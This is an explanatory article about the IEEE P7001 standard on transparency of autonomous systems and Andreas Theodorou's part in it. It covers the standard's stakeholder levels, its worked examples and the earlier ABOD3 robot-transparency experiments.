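# Andreas Theodorou and the IEEE P7001 standard on transparency of autonomous systems

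## What is IEEE P7001, and what was Theodorou's part in it?

IEEE P7001 was a project of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) to write a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, meaning robots and software that make their own decisions in response to input, with varying degrees of human involvement. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, led the volunteer working group that drafted the text. The IEEE approved the standard in December 2021 and published it in March 2022 as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard grades a system's transparency separately for five groups of people, from users to accident investigators. Andreas Theodorou, a computer scientist who works on responsible AI, was a member of the working group and co-wrote, with twelve others, a 2021 paper that explains the draft to other researchers.

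### Standards and working groups

A technical standard is an agreed way of doing something, which experts write down so that others can follow it and check whether they have. According to Bryson and Winfield's *Standardizing Ethical Design for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2017), a system complies with a standard if someone can show that it follows the standard, which gives its users some reason to be confident in its safety or reliability. Most standards deal with matters that few people think about. In *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI* (2019), Winfield counted 22,482 standards at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) alone, including one for manual toothbrushes and another for electric ones.

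P7001 sets requirements that a system must meet, whereas the British standard BS 8611, published in April 2016, offers guidance. BS 8611 lists 20 ethical hazards that a robot may pose, such as deception or loss of trust, and advises designers on how to reduce each. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, call P7001's requirements normative, meaning that a system, its documentation and the processes behind its design and testing must satisfy them before anyone can label it compliant. For instance, a manufacturer that claims even the lowest grade of transparency for accident investigators has to fit its robot with a recording device.

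The IEEE's standards board authorises a project (the P in P7001 stands for project), a working group of volunteers writes and revises the text, and the board approves the final version after a ballot. According to StandICT.eu's *IEEE* entry for P7001, any expert may join a working group and contribute, but to vote in a ballot an expert must either pay for membership of the IEEE Standards Association or pay a fee for that ballot. Because joining a working group is easy, membership alone is little evidence of how much someone wrote.

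### From an ethics initiative to a standard

P7001 grew out of a wider initiative on the ethics of robots and AI, which the IEEE Standards Association, the IEEE's standards-writing arm, began in April 2016. Winfield considers its launch a turning point. He thinks every standard rests on some ethical principle, if only that products should do no harm, but that engineers had almost always left the principle unstated. He reserves the term "explicit ethical standard" for one that addresses a stated ethical concern and tries to remove, reduce or at least expose the harm. By that definition, BS 8611 was almost certainly the first in robotics, and it was at most a few weeks old when the IEEE initiative began. IEEE Standards University's *Ethical Standards for AI/AS Development* reports, on hearsay, that P7000, the first project in the new series, was the first in the IEEE's history to deal directly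 with applied ethics.

In an informal survey in December 2017, Winfield found ten sets of principles for robotics and AI, seven of them published that year. They largely agreed that robots and AI should do no harm, respect privacy, be transparent, and leave responsibility with people. But a designer who accepted all ten would still not have known what to build. Winfield argues for ethical standards because they turn a principle into something a designer can carry out.

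The IEEE made that step part of the initiative's procedure. The initiative's first major publication, *Ethically Aligned Design*, came out in December 2016 as a discussion document open to public comment. Eight committees produced its draft issues and recommendations, about 60 in all, and each committee also had to identify issues that a new standard could address. One of the document's general principles was that people should always be able to discover the basis of an autonomous system's decision. In its statement of the standard's purpose, the IEEE describes the P7001 working group as a direct response to a recommendation in the general principles section. P7001 was one of four such standards projects in May 2017, alongside ones on ethical design, data privacy and algorithmic bias, and there were fourteen by 2019.

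The IEEE authorised P7001 on 7 December 2016 (IEEE, 2022). Its joint sponsors were the intelligent transportation systems committee of the IEEE's Vehicular Technology Society and the Robotics and Automation Society. The launch announcement, carried by Disruptive.Asia as *IEEE launches standards project to ensure transparency in autonomous systems*, already lists Winfield as chair and includes the IEEE's invitation to join the working group.

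Winfield set out his plan on 3 February 2017 in a post on the robotics site Robohub, *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He wrote that he believed there were five distinct groups of stakeholders: users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. He asked readers to treat this as work in progress and left room for more groups, but the number stayed at five. He separated the groups because they need different things. An elderly woman does not have to understand her care robot as well as the engineer who repairs it, but she does need to be able to ask it why it has just done something odd and get an answer she can follow. An accident investigator needs a log of what happened before and during the accident, like the one from an aircraft's flight data recorder. Winfield also announced that the project would produce "measurable,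 testable levels of transparency", a phrase the IEEE still uses to describe the finished standard.

Three months later Bryson and Winfield presented the same five groups in nearly the same words, but described them as categories the working group had identified. Since the post came first and Winfield wrote it in the first person, it seems most likely that he proposed the division and the group adopted it. He thanked several people for their support or for discussions on transparency, including John Havens and Kay Firth-Butterfield of the IEEE initiative and the computer scientist Michael Fisher, but not Theodorou.

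The outline of the standard existed within two months of the project's authorisation, and the working group spent most of the following years on the definitions. It had to describe each level for each of the five stakeholder groups in terms general enough for any autonomous system and precise enough to test. A 76-page draft, D1, is dated June 2020. Winfield, Booth and colleagues submitted their paper on it in February 2021, and the journal *Frontiers in Robotics and AI* published it on 26 July. The IEEE's board approved the standard on 8 December 2021, five years and a day after authorising the project, and the IEEE published it on 4 March 2022. The paper is the fullest public explanation of the group's reasoning, but it describes a draft, and the final wording may differ in places. The IEEE takes a standard off its active list if no one has revised it within ten years, so IEEE 7001-2021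 must be revised by the end of 2031 to stay active.

### Theodorou's career

According to his *Short CV*, Theodorou took a first degree in computing at the University of Surrey and began a doctorate at the University of Bath in September 2015. His supervisor was Joanna Bryson, who co-wrote the 2017 article with Winfield; Bath's record also names Stephen Payne. The university awarded the doctorate on 19 June 2019 for a thesis on transparency as a tool of AI governance. The thesis presents ABOD3, his software for displaying a robot's decision-making, and experiments on how seeing that display changes people's understanding of the robot.

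By then he had moved to Umeå University in Sweden, where he started as a research engineer in January 2019. That June he became a postdoctoral researcher under Virginia Dignum, who leads the university's group on responsible AI, and from April 2021 he was a research fellow. He also co-founded a spin-off company, VeRAI, and became its chief executive. He later held a post at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia in Barcelona and has since moved to industry, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's author note for *Trustworthy AI* (2026), which gives no dates for the post. He wrote that textbook with Dignum and three others for Cambridge University Press.

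P7001 was one of several standards efforts Theodorou took part in. In *Biography*, he describes himself as an active member of the IEEE's P7001 series, of the subcommittee on AI that ISO runs jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, and of ART/1, the AI committee of the British Standards Institution (BSI). In the autumn of 2019, he was also one of thirteen interviewers who asked companies and public bodies across Europe how well they could use the 131-question checklist attached to the European Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Many interviewees thought the checklist was too long and too abstract, and that it lacked any means of enforcement or of distinguishing more mature practice from less mature practice.

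He reported these results in *Towards AI Governance* (2022), slides from a 2020 winter school that partly explain what he wanted from standards. He complains that organisations keep rewriting the same high-level statements, and that the lack of agreed definitions creates loopholes. He presents standards, including P7001, as part of the solution, but says legislation has to give them "teeth". He does not mention helping to write them.

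### The record of his role

Theodorou is listed as an author of the 2021 paper. He is also one of 21 people credited with the standard itself in the UWE Bristol repository's entry for Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022), *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. All 13 people who wrote the paper are among the 21. He is tenth on the paper's list and eighteenth on the repository's, but both lists are roughly alphabetical apart from a few names at the beginning or end, so his position on them doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

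The paper also includes a statement of each author's contribution. Winfield was lead author and led the final editing. All thirteen authors contributed ideas and material, and eleven of them, including Theodorou, supported Winfield in the editing. The statement has nothing more on Theodorou, and it doesn't attribute any passage or definition to a particular author. It also covers only the paper, which a footnote describes as the authors' own view and not necessarily that of the working group. For the standard itself, the repository's list is better evidence, but it doesn't break down the work.

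Theodorou does not seem to have held an office in the group. The IEEE names Winfield as chair. Emerj, a business research firm that put questions to the people behind the IEEE's ethics projects, names Winfield and Nell Watson as the chairs who replied for P7001. Theodorou's CV lists his advisory boards, research clusters and workshop committees, but no position at P7001.

It is harder to establish when he joined. The earliest dated record of his membership is the programme note for his ART-AI seminar of 29 October 2020, *AI, Policy and Standards with Andreas Theodorou*, which introduces him as a contributing member of the P7001 series. By then the draft was four months old. He may well have joined much earlier. Bryson was working on P7001 by May 2017, while she was supervising his doctorate, and a student of hers who was building transparency tools for robots would have been an obvious recruit.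 In the abstract of his 2019 thesis, *AI Governance Through a Transparency Lens*, Theodorou writes that the research had already contributed to policy, including standards, but he does not name the standards and could have meant ISO's or the BSI's. Neither his CV nor his biography says when he joined or identifies a clause, level or definition that he drafted.

The lists also have gaps. Neither includes Bryson, although she and Winfield wrote in 2017 that they were both involved in the project. The acknowledgements in the 2021 paper include past as well as present members of the group, so membership evidently changed over the five years. An early member could have shaped the text and left before anyone compiled the credits, and a late one could have received the same credit as someone who had been there from the start.

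In their paper on P7001, Winfield, Booth and colleagues cite four publications that Theodorou wrote or co-wrote. They quote a sentence from one of these, a 2017 paper by Theodorou, Robert Wortham and Bryson, when explaining the standard's definition of transparency. The sentence concerns what a person should be able to ask of a system before we call it transparent. This is the closest thing in the record to a contribution attributed to Theodorou, though Wortham also co-wrote the P7001 paper and could just as easily have introduced the sentence.

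## What does the standard require, and for whom?

*IEEE P7001* quotes a sentence in which Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson want people to be able to request a meaningful explanation of a system's status, at a given moment or over a period, or of the general principles by which it makes decisions. This covers both a robot that answers its owner on the spot and a log that an investigator opens months after an accident, and the standard has requirements for each.

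### Transparency and explainability

The working group wrote its own definition of transparency because the existing ones disagreed. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena surveyed 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in 2019 and found transparency in 73, more than any other principle, but its meaning varied. The UK research council behind an early set of robotics principles wanted robots not to hide that they are machines, while the OECD wanted people to be able to understand and challenge a system's outcomes.

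P7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of something the system did or decided, and presented in a form and at a level of detail that are meaningful to the stakeholder. Honesty rules out deceptive statements as well as false ones, so a care robot that acts on a timer could not tell its owner that it came because it was worried about her. An accurate parts list would not meet the requirement about causes if someone wanted to know why the robot stopped in a doorway. The appropriate form and level of detail depend on the stakeholder, since a log of motor commands is useful to an accident investigator but not to most owners.

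The definition mentions designers because the drafters thought AI technology was inseparable from the people and organisations around it. The standard therefore requires a lot of documentation, from manuals to records of development decisions, and a company can fall short on transparency even if its robot behaves perfectly.

P7001 defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, which makes it a part of transparency. A sensor log that only an engineer can read makes a robot more transparent but not more explainable. Explanations also have limits, since a robot may answer one question truthfully and leave most of its workings obscure.

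These definitions come from draft D1, as *IEEE P7001* describes it. The same paper also gives the compliance rule and two worked examples, a fictional robot teddy bear called RoboTED and a fictional maker of cleaning robots called nextVac. Its tables of levels are abridged and cover only robots. Two later works provide a partial check. *AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed draft D4 for the European Commission's research service. That draft dates from October 2021, two months before the IEEE approved the standard. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) summarises parts of the published standard, which is 54 pages long, 22 fewer than D1.

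### Which systems the standard covers

The published scope covers all autonomous systems. The IEEE gives vehicles with automated driving and care robots as physical examples, and chatbots and medical diagnosis software as non-physical ones. The standard focuses mainly on systems that could cause harm, including psychological, economic and reputational damage. The scope also includes systems that use machine learning, the data sets used to train them, and the engineering process.

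The standard does not cover the transparency of one system to another. If two driverless cars negotiate which of them crosses a junction first, it sets no requirements for what either car discloses to the other. It does cover how subsystems interact within a single system, such as how a car's camera software passes information to its route planner. What the standard requires could therefore depend on where a manufacturer draws the boundary of a system, since fifty warehouse robots under one controller might count as one system or as fifty.

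The IEEE calls 7001 an "umbrella" standard, from which others could write narrower standards for vehicles or healthcare. It sets out what an assessor must be able to find once designers have finished a system, but does not advise designers on how to make the system transparent.

### Users and the public

People who specify, design, build, operate and maintain autonomous systems apply the standard, which is meant to benefit the five stakeholder groups. Users and the wider public are mostly not experts, so for them transparency largely means explainability.

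Users need to understand a system well enough to trust it to the right degree. *IEEE P7001* gives the example of a care robot whose owner asks it, "what would you do if I fell down?" A simple answer would help her build a mental model of how the robot will behave. The transparency levels for users range from a manual to this kind of conversation.

| Level | Robots, in *IEEE P7001* (draft D1) | All systems, in the published standard as Winikoff and colleagues summarise it |
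|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No transparency |
| 1 | A user manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances | Information on how the system works in general, including the data it uses where relevant |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | The same information in interactive form |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in speech or on a screen | Answers to "why?" questions about specific cases |
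| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" | Answers to hypothetical "what if?" questions |
| 5 | Not defined | Continuous explanation that adapts to the user's information needs and context |

The two versions agree up to level 4. The paper left level 5 blank, but by publication the working group had filled it with a system that keeps explaining itself without waiting for a question. The short table also omits some detail about who counts as a user. According to Soler Garrido and colleagues, draft D4 distinguished lay users from experts in the field where the system works, such as doctors, and from "superusers" who diagnose faults and carry out maintenance. For experts and superusers, even the lower levels required training material that covered safe operation and supervision and let them rehearse using the system.

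Members of the public never chose to use the system, but they may share a pavement or a hospital corridor with it. They also need some understanding of the technology to take part in debates about which robots are acceptable. Level 1 for this group follows the "Turing Red Flag" law, which the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed in 2016. Under this law, people should be unlikely to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of an interaction. The next levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects, since its sensors may well record passers-by.

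### Certifiers, investigators and lawyers

The other three groups are experts. Safety certifiers need evidence that the designer has verified the system (checked that it behaves safely and correctly) and validated it (checked that it is fit for its purpose). How much evidence they need depends on the stakes, so a car's autopilot requires far more than a music recommender. At the lowest level, the designer gives certifiers documents, including at least a technical specification. In the nextVac example, level 3 adds a simulation of the robot. Higher levels may require the source code and everything else a certifier would need to repeat the tests. For a system that learns, they may also require details of what is in its training data and where the data came from.

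Accident investigators need a log like a flight data recorder's and, ideally, a record of what the system decided before the accident. Draft D1 set these levels for robots:

| Level | What accident investigators must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A device on the robot that records the situation around it before and during an accident, for playback |
| 2 | A log, with dates and times, of the robot's sensor inputs, its users' commands and its actuator outputs (what its motors did) |
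| 3 | As level 2, but the log conforms to an existing open or industry standard and includes the robot's high-level decisions |
| 4 | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | As level 4, with tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

Winikoff and colleagues confirm that the published standard still requires an event data recorder for this group. The most important step is probably from level 2 to level 4. Some driverless cars carried only simple event recorders, and according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, investigators could tell from the data what had gone wrong but not why. To log reasons, a manufacturer has to expose processes inside the control system that outsiders cannot normally access.

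Level 3 was awkward in 2021 for the simpler reason that most designers had no standard to conform to. The car industry had one for event recorders, but robots in general did not. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard for robots that interact with people. Their draft has fields for data such as motor positions, touch sensors and camera frames, and one for a decision code together with the reason for it, which is what level 4 needs. But that field and every sensor and motor field are optional, so a robot's records could be empty apart from housekeeping data such as the time and a checksum. A manufacturer could therefore comply fully with the draft and still miss level 2. The draft was also version 0.1, which they published for comment, so it hardly counted as an existing standard.

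Winfield and colleagues point out that the same log could help a robot answer its user's "why did you just do that?" questions. A designer who reaches level 4 for investigators would therefore have done much of the work needed to reach level 3 for users. They acknowledge that the robot would have to read its own recorder, but the draft allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder.

Lawyers and expert witnesses rely heavily on the information given to the other groups, and they especially need to understand an investigator's findings. Their levels concern the company more than the machine. In the nextVac example, level 1 is certified quality management, level 2 is an ethical risk assessment (a structured search for ways the product could harm people, including psychologically or through loss of privacy), level 3 is a process of ethical governance, and level 4 is a complete audit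 trail for all of these.

### Why a robot can reach level 4 without a manual

The investigators' levels are cumulative, as they are for most groups in *IEEE P7001*. Each adds to the same record, and a log can't contain the reasons for a robot's decisions without the decisions themselves. The users' levels are different kinds of help, and none depends on another. A designer may supply an interactive simulation instead of a written manual, or both. By the same logic, a robot that answers "what would you do if …?" meets level 4 for users even if it has no manual and cannot explain what it has just done.

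An assessor has to list every level that a system meets for users, for example "1, 2", but needs only a single number for investigators. If a system meets only level 4 for users, the designer has built something difficult, but the owner may still not know how to use the robot.

### From a quality to a test

The working group decided early on to use thresholds, because no instrument measures transparency the way a meter measures energy consumption. For each level, the standard describes a property in words, and the assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has it, such as whether a robot keeps a log with dates and times. The five levels were a compromise between a reasonably fine scale and steps that an assessor could tell apart. The wording still leaves some room for judgement. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that D4 relied on terms such as "detailed", "appropriate" and "accessible",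 which two assessors might apply differently.

The group also chose to set levels that would stretch designers, in keeping with the rest of the IEEE's ethics series. If the levels had matched existing practice, good manufacturers would have reached the top straight away and had nothing further to aim for. Level 1 requires what a well-designed system of the time would already have or could easily add. Levels 2 and above require more, and in some cases this meant using techniques that researchers were still developing. The group allowed for advances in the near and, to some extent, the medium term, such as explainable machine learning, but not for distant ones such as artificial general intelligence.

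In 2021, levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics, and two years later Soler Garrido and colleagues still expected the highest levels to be difficult to achieve. Chatbots have since made part of what these levels require seem easy. Winikoff and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a three-day itinerary in Wellington, then asked why it had recommended a wine region and why it had left out a particular café. It did quite well, though they had expected it to do relatively poorly. But they had no information about whether any steps had been taken to ensure that the explanations matched the actual reasons, and P7001's definition of transparency includes only honest information. A designer can now easily add a "why" function, but it is much harder to show that its answers meet that definition.

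A system complies with the standard if it meets level 1 for at least one of the five groups, so a vacuum cleaner with an adequate manual and nothing else would qualify. *IEEE P7001* therefore treats it as misleading to say only that a system "is compliant with P7001", and asks for a rating for each group. The groups are independent, so a high level for one doesn't imply any particular level for the others. The standard doesn't specify which levels are enough. That depends on the harm a system could do, and the paper recommends an ethical risk assessment, for instance with BS 8611, to decide.

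### Assessing RoboTED

A System Transparency Assessment (STA) rates the transparency of an existing system. *IEEE P7001* demonstrates one on RoboTED, a robot teddy bear that Winfield and Katie Winkle had invented for an earlier exercise in ethical risk assessment. RoboTED connects to the internet over WiFi and talks with a child using speech recognition and a chatbot in the cloud. Its eyes are cameras that let it recognise faces, and it can shuffle and crawl on motorised limbs. The risk assessment found that people could trip over it and that its batteries could overheat. It also found that a child might become addicted to the bear or come to believe that it cared for them, that parents might trust it too much, and that hackers might access its images and voice clips. The original design kept no log of events, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate. Winfield and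 Winkle recommended a data recorder, and the transparency assessment assumes that the manufacturer has fitted one. Without it, RoboTED would presumably have scored 0 for transparency to investigators.

For users, RoboTED earns level 1 with a manual that tells parents how to introduce the toy to a child, what the risks of addiction, deception and over-trust are, how to guard against hacking, and how to check that personal data is gone. An interactive online guide for parents and children earns it level 2. The bear can hold a conversation, but its chatbot cannot necessarily report why the robot's arm has just moved, and the assessment does not give it level 3.

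The robot bear gets level 1 for the public because it announces that it is a robot whenever someone switches it on or it wakes from sleep. A visiting child may still not realise that the bear's eyes are cameras. The standard begins to deal with that gap at level 2, which the bear does not reach.

The other three ratings are all 2. Certifiers can see that RoboTED meets the European safety standard for electric toys, and can read descriptions of the system and of how its maker validated it. Investigators have the new log of inputs, commands and movements. Lawyers can obtain the ethical risk assessment. However, level 1 for lawyers in the nextVac example is certified quality management, and RoboTED's entry doesn't include it. If the lawyers' levels are cumulative, the manufacturer would still have to show that it has certified quality management to justify the 2.

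There is no overall score. RoboTED's result is the whole set of ratings, with the evidence for each.

### Specifying a hospital cleaner

A System Transparency Specification (STS) uses the same levels before or during design. For example, nextVac makes vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to sell one to hospitals, clinics and care homes. After talking to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, it chooses levels 1 and 2 for both users and the public, level 3 for certifiers and investigators, and level 4 for lawyers. It then drafts a product specification, puts it through an ethical risk assessment, and repeats the process until the design is feasible and deals with the risks.

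The company also has to justify rejecting the levels it leaves out. It rejects levels 3 and 4 for users because the robot has only a few behaviours, and lights and sounds will show which one it is performing. That seems reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but much less so for a system whose advice someone has to weigh. According to Winikoff and colleagues, clinicians in the published standard's example of a medical diagnosis system must be able to ask it both "why?" and "what if?".

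For investigators, nextVac does not log the reasons for its decisions, on the grounds that the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. The second justification is stronger, because if the control program never changes, an investigator can feed the logged sensor readings back through it and should be able to work out why the robot turned left. If a robot learns, the program that made the decision may no longer exist by the time anyone investigates, and a log of reasons could be the only evidence left.

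## What did the earlier robot research find, and how much of it reached the standard?

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson proposed a definition of transparency in their workshop paper *Why is my robot behaving like that?* in April 2016, eight months before the IEEE authorised P7001. Over the next three years, they developed a display of a robot's decision-making and, with other colleagues, tested its effect on people watching the robot. *IEEE P7001* uses an altered form of the definition but does not cite the two experiments that measured how well people understood the robot.

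### An always-available report

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson made the argument more fully a year later in a journal article, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017). They reviewed the existing ideas of what makes a robot transparent and considered them all too narrow. The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), for example, had a principle that robots should not hide that they are machines, but a manufacturer could arguably comply just by putting technical documentation online. Theodorou and colleagues objected that users would then have to find, read and understand this documentation, which some could not do.

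Other researchers had treated transparency as error reporting. In a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who got feedback on an automated system's failures learned when to rely on it. In 2006, Kim and Hinds tested a robot that alerted people when it classified its own behaviour as abnormal. Theodorou and colleagues pointed out that a robot may fail to detect its own abnormal behaviour, although they accepted that machines can often detect that something is wrong without identifying the cause. Their main objection was that both approaches deal only with exceptional situations, whereas people also need to understand a robot's ordinary behaviour.

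They therefore defined transparency as an always-available means of reporting a system's behaviour, reliability, senses and goals. A user should be able to ask what the robot can do, what it is trying to do and how far it has got, what it is sensing, how reliable it is, and whether anything unexpected has happened. The answers should be accurate and understandable. The workshop version used the term "always-on", which suggests that the robot reports constantly, whereas an always-available mechanism need not report until someone asks.

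Theodorou and colleagues also argued that a robot that showed everything to everyone would be unusable. An earlier field study had found that people without a technical background could grasp basic ideas from machine learning but neither understood nor remembered raw sensor data. Developers, however, need that data to calibrate the robot. The right amount of detail would also depend on the type of robot and its purpose. Someone supervising a swarm might want one figure for overall progress instead of a report from every machine, and a military operator would need far more detail than a visitor talking to a robot receptionist. The researchers presented this as a hypothesis and called for further work to test it.

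### How ABOD3 displays a plan

The robot in their experiments, R5, was a cheap tracked vehicle that searched a room for people. It used a planner called Instinct. In his doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds* (2018), Wortham says he developed Instinct to control a mobile robot of his own design, presumably R5.

R5's plan has six "drives", or possible goals, each with a priority and a condition that triggers it. For example, the Detect Human drive starts when R5 has travelled some distance since it last found a person, is close to an obstacle, and senses heat that could come from a body. R5 then moves about and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to move, because that movement keeps triggering the heat sensor. Another drive, Sleep, gains priority as time passes and eventually shuts the robot down for a while to save its battery. R5 sleeps only near an obstacle, so that nobody trips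 over it. When a change in the situation triggers a more urgent drive, the planner interrupts whatever R5 is doing.

Whenever the planner calls part of the plan, it sends a short text message over WiFi to a server. ABOD3 draws the plan as a tree, whose parts glow more brightly the more often the planner calls them and fade when it stops. A viewer can hide the lower branches and see only the drives. ABOD3 can also replay a recorded log alongside a video of the robot, so both a bystander watching the robot and a developer looking for a fault afterwards can use it. It is a complete rebuild of ABODE, an older editor built by Steve Gray and Simon Jones.

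The method suits R5 because a person wrote its plan and named every drive, but a neural network has no such plan to display.

### The two experiments

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether ABOD3 helped people who had never seen the robot. For the first experiment, they filmed R5 moving around a pen with a researcher and asked 45 people to watch the five-minute video online. One group of 22 saw only the robot, and the other 23 people also saw ABOD3's display of the six drives. The researchers had matched the groups, giving priority to gender and the number of programmers.

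The viewers then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why it kept stopping, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. One researcher, who did not know which group an answer came from, marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. The question about stopping was ambiguous because R5 stopped briefly to scan as well as to sleep, so the researchers dropped it. The maximum score was therefore 6.

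They ran the second experiment over three days at At-Bristol, a science centre, where 55 adults watched R5 in person for at least three minutes. A large screen at the front of the pen showed the live ABOD3 display during some periods but not others.

| | Video, no display | Video, with display | Live robot, no display | Live robot, with display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
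| Average accuracy score | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Average rating of its intelligence (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.74 | 2.96 | 3.15 |

The improvement in accuracy was large in both experiments and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 for the live robot). The video experiment also showed that people's own judgement of whether they understand a robot is risky to rely on. Without the display, two thirds of viewers said they understood what R5 was trying to do, but their average score was less than a third of the maximum.

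The scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable. For the live robot, Wortham and colleagues reworded the question about stopping and counted the answers toward the score. That should have raised the maximum to 8, but their table still gives the range as 0 to 6. This doesn't affect the comparison between people with and without the display at the science centre. The two groups were fairly well balanced, though the people who saw the display were on average eight years younger and more of them had science or engineering degrees.

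A more serious limitation is that the display gave away part of the answer. One of its boxes was labelled "Detect Human", so a viewer could learn the robot's task by reading the label. Participants were not asked what R5 would do next or in a new situation, which would have been a better test of a mental model. The experiments also compared the display only with no explanation, so they provide no evidence that it works better than a good leaflet.

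Many people who saw the display still misunderstood the robot. Viewers with science and engineering degrees wrote that R5 was building a 3D map, was aiming for a black spot in a picture, or might be about to throw something into a bucket. Scores varied more among people who saw the display than among those who didn't, so it may have helped some people a lot and others hardly at all.

In the video experiment, people who saw the display were more likely than those who didn't to say R5 was thinking, although they did not rate it as more intelligent. The researchers had expected seeing the mechanism to make people less likely to describe the robot in human terms. The difference in the video experiment was only just significant, and with the live robot it was smaller and not significant. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and were surprised by how many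 steps the robot went through. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson had already published the video results in *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016), as those of a "small pilot study".

### A phone app and a driverless car

ABOD3 needs a computer and a screen, which someone who meets a robot in a corridor will not have. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues therefore built ABOD3-AR, an augmented-reality phone app described in *Improving Robot Transparency* (2019). The user points the phone's camera at the robot and draws a rectangle around it, and the app then displays the robot's plan next to it on the screen. The app shows only the drives at first, and the user can tap one to see the parts of the plan beneath it.

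They tested the app on 45 people, about half of whom had it while they watched R5. Of the 20 in each group who answered the question, 17 with the app said they would trust a robot like R5 in their home, compared with 11 without it. (The description of the method reverses the groups, but the tables and discussion support this reading.) People with the app also rated R5 as friendlier, livelier and more alive. This partly answers a worry in the 2017 article that transparency might make a companion robot less appealing and so less useful. About half of each group said the robot was thinking.

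The main hypothesis was that the app would give people more accurate mental models, but Rotsidis and colleagues did not score the answers for accuracy. They suggest that people with the app trusted R5 more because they could see that it had no recording equipment, but one app user wrote that the robot was "occasionally taking pictures". More trust is only an improvement if the robot deserves it, which the study did not measure. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* provides better evidence that this kind of app helps people predict a robot. It reports that people who saw a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones through a phone became significantly better at anticipating its behaviour and spotting hazards.

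In the abstract of his thesis, Theodorou writes that participants in three human-robot studies saw the robots as less anthropomorphic when they had the display. If he means the two R5 experiments and the app study, he oversimplifies the results. Video viewers who had the display were more likely to say that R5 was thinking, and app users rated it as more alive. The app study does provide some support for his reading, since several people without the app called R5 "he" and nobody with it did.

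The thesis also includes an experiment on explanations after an accident. Wilson and Theodorou (2019), in *Slam the Brakes*, put people in virtual reality as passengers in a car that had to hit one of two pedestrians. One group believed that a human was driving. A second group knew that the car was autonomous but were not told how it chose, and for a third group the car reported which of the pedestrians' characteristics had influenced its decision. The background was the Moral Machine, a survey of people's intuitions about whom a driverless car should spare. In his slides *Responsible AI Frameworks*, Theodorou (2022) says the aim was to see how people perceive such decisions when the car imposes other people's preferences on them.

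Participants found the car that explained its decisions significantly more mechanical and utilitarian, and the results suggested that people find it harder to forgive a machine-like system than a human. Some participants were distressed that the car chose between people by their social and demographic characteristics. The honest explanation seems to have made the car less acceptable because it revealed something people objected to. Revealing such things is arguably the purpose of transparency, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid being transparent.

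### What the 2021 paper cites

*IEEE P7001* cites the 2017 article in four places. Two of the citations support the statements that researchers have no single definition of transparency and that different stakeholders need different things. Another is in a list of emerging methods for answering users' questions, and one credits the article with the sentence about what a person should be able to request from a system.

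The paper puts that sentence in quotation marks, but the accepted manuscript of the 2017 article words it differently. The journal could have changed the sentence after accepting the article, but that would be an unusually large change, and some of the quoted wording first appears in Theodorou's later work.

| | Who can ask | What they get | What it is about | What time it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
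| Theodorou and colleagues, 2016 and 2017 | The end user | Accurate interpretations | Capabilities, goals, progress, sensory inputs, reliability and unexpected events | Mainly the present |
| Theodorou's thesis abstract, 2019 | Not specified | An accurate interpretation | The agent's status | Any point in time, or a specific period |
| *IEEE P7001*, 2021 | The stakeholder | Meaningful explanations | The system's status, or the general principles behind its decisions | A specific moment or a specific period |

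The thesis abstract already replaces the long list with "status" and adds a period of time. Only the 2021 version adds "stakeholder" and the general principles. Those two additions suit a standard that has to serve investigators and lawyers as well as users, so someone probably adapted the sentence for P7001 and kept the original credit.

The new version also lost the older definition's explicit mention of reliability. A request for a system's status may or may not bring an answer about it, and none of the user levels in the paper's table mentions it. "Accurate" became "meaningful", but P7001's main definition covers accuracy by requiring the information to be honest.

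The paper also cites a 2020 article by Theodorou and Dignum, *Towards Ethical and Socio-Legal Governance in AI*, for the view that there can arguably be no universally accepted definition of any ethical value. It uses this view to justify a definition that only has to work within the standard. It cites a 2019 chapter by Bryson and Theodorou to support its remark that records of past events can help ensure accountability. The paper mentions the ABOD3-AR study only as one of two examples of research on explaining robots, and does not give the study's results.

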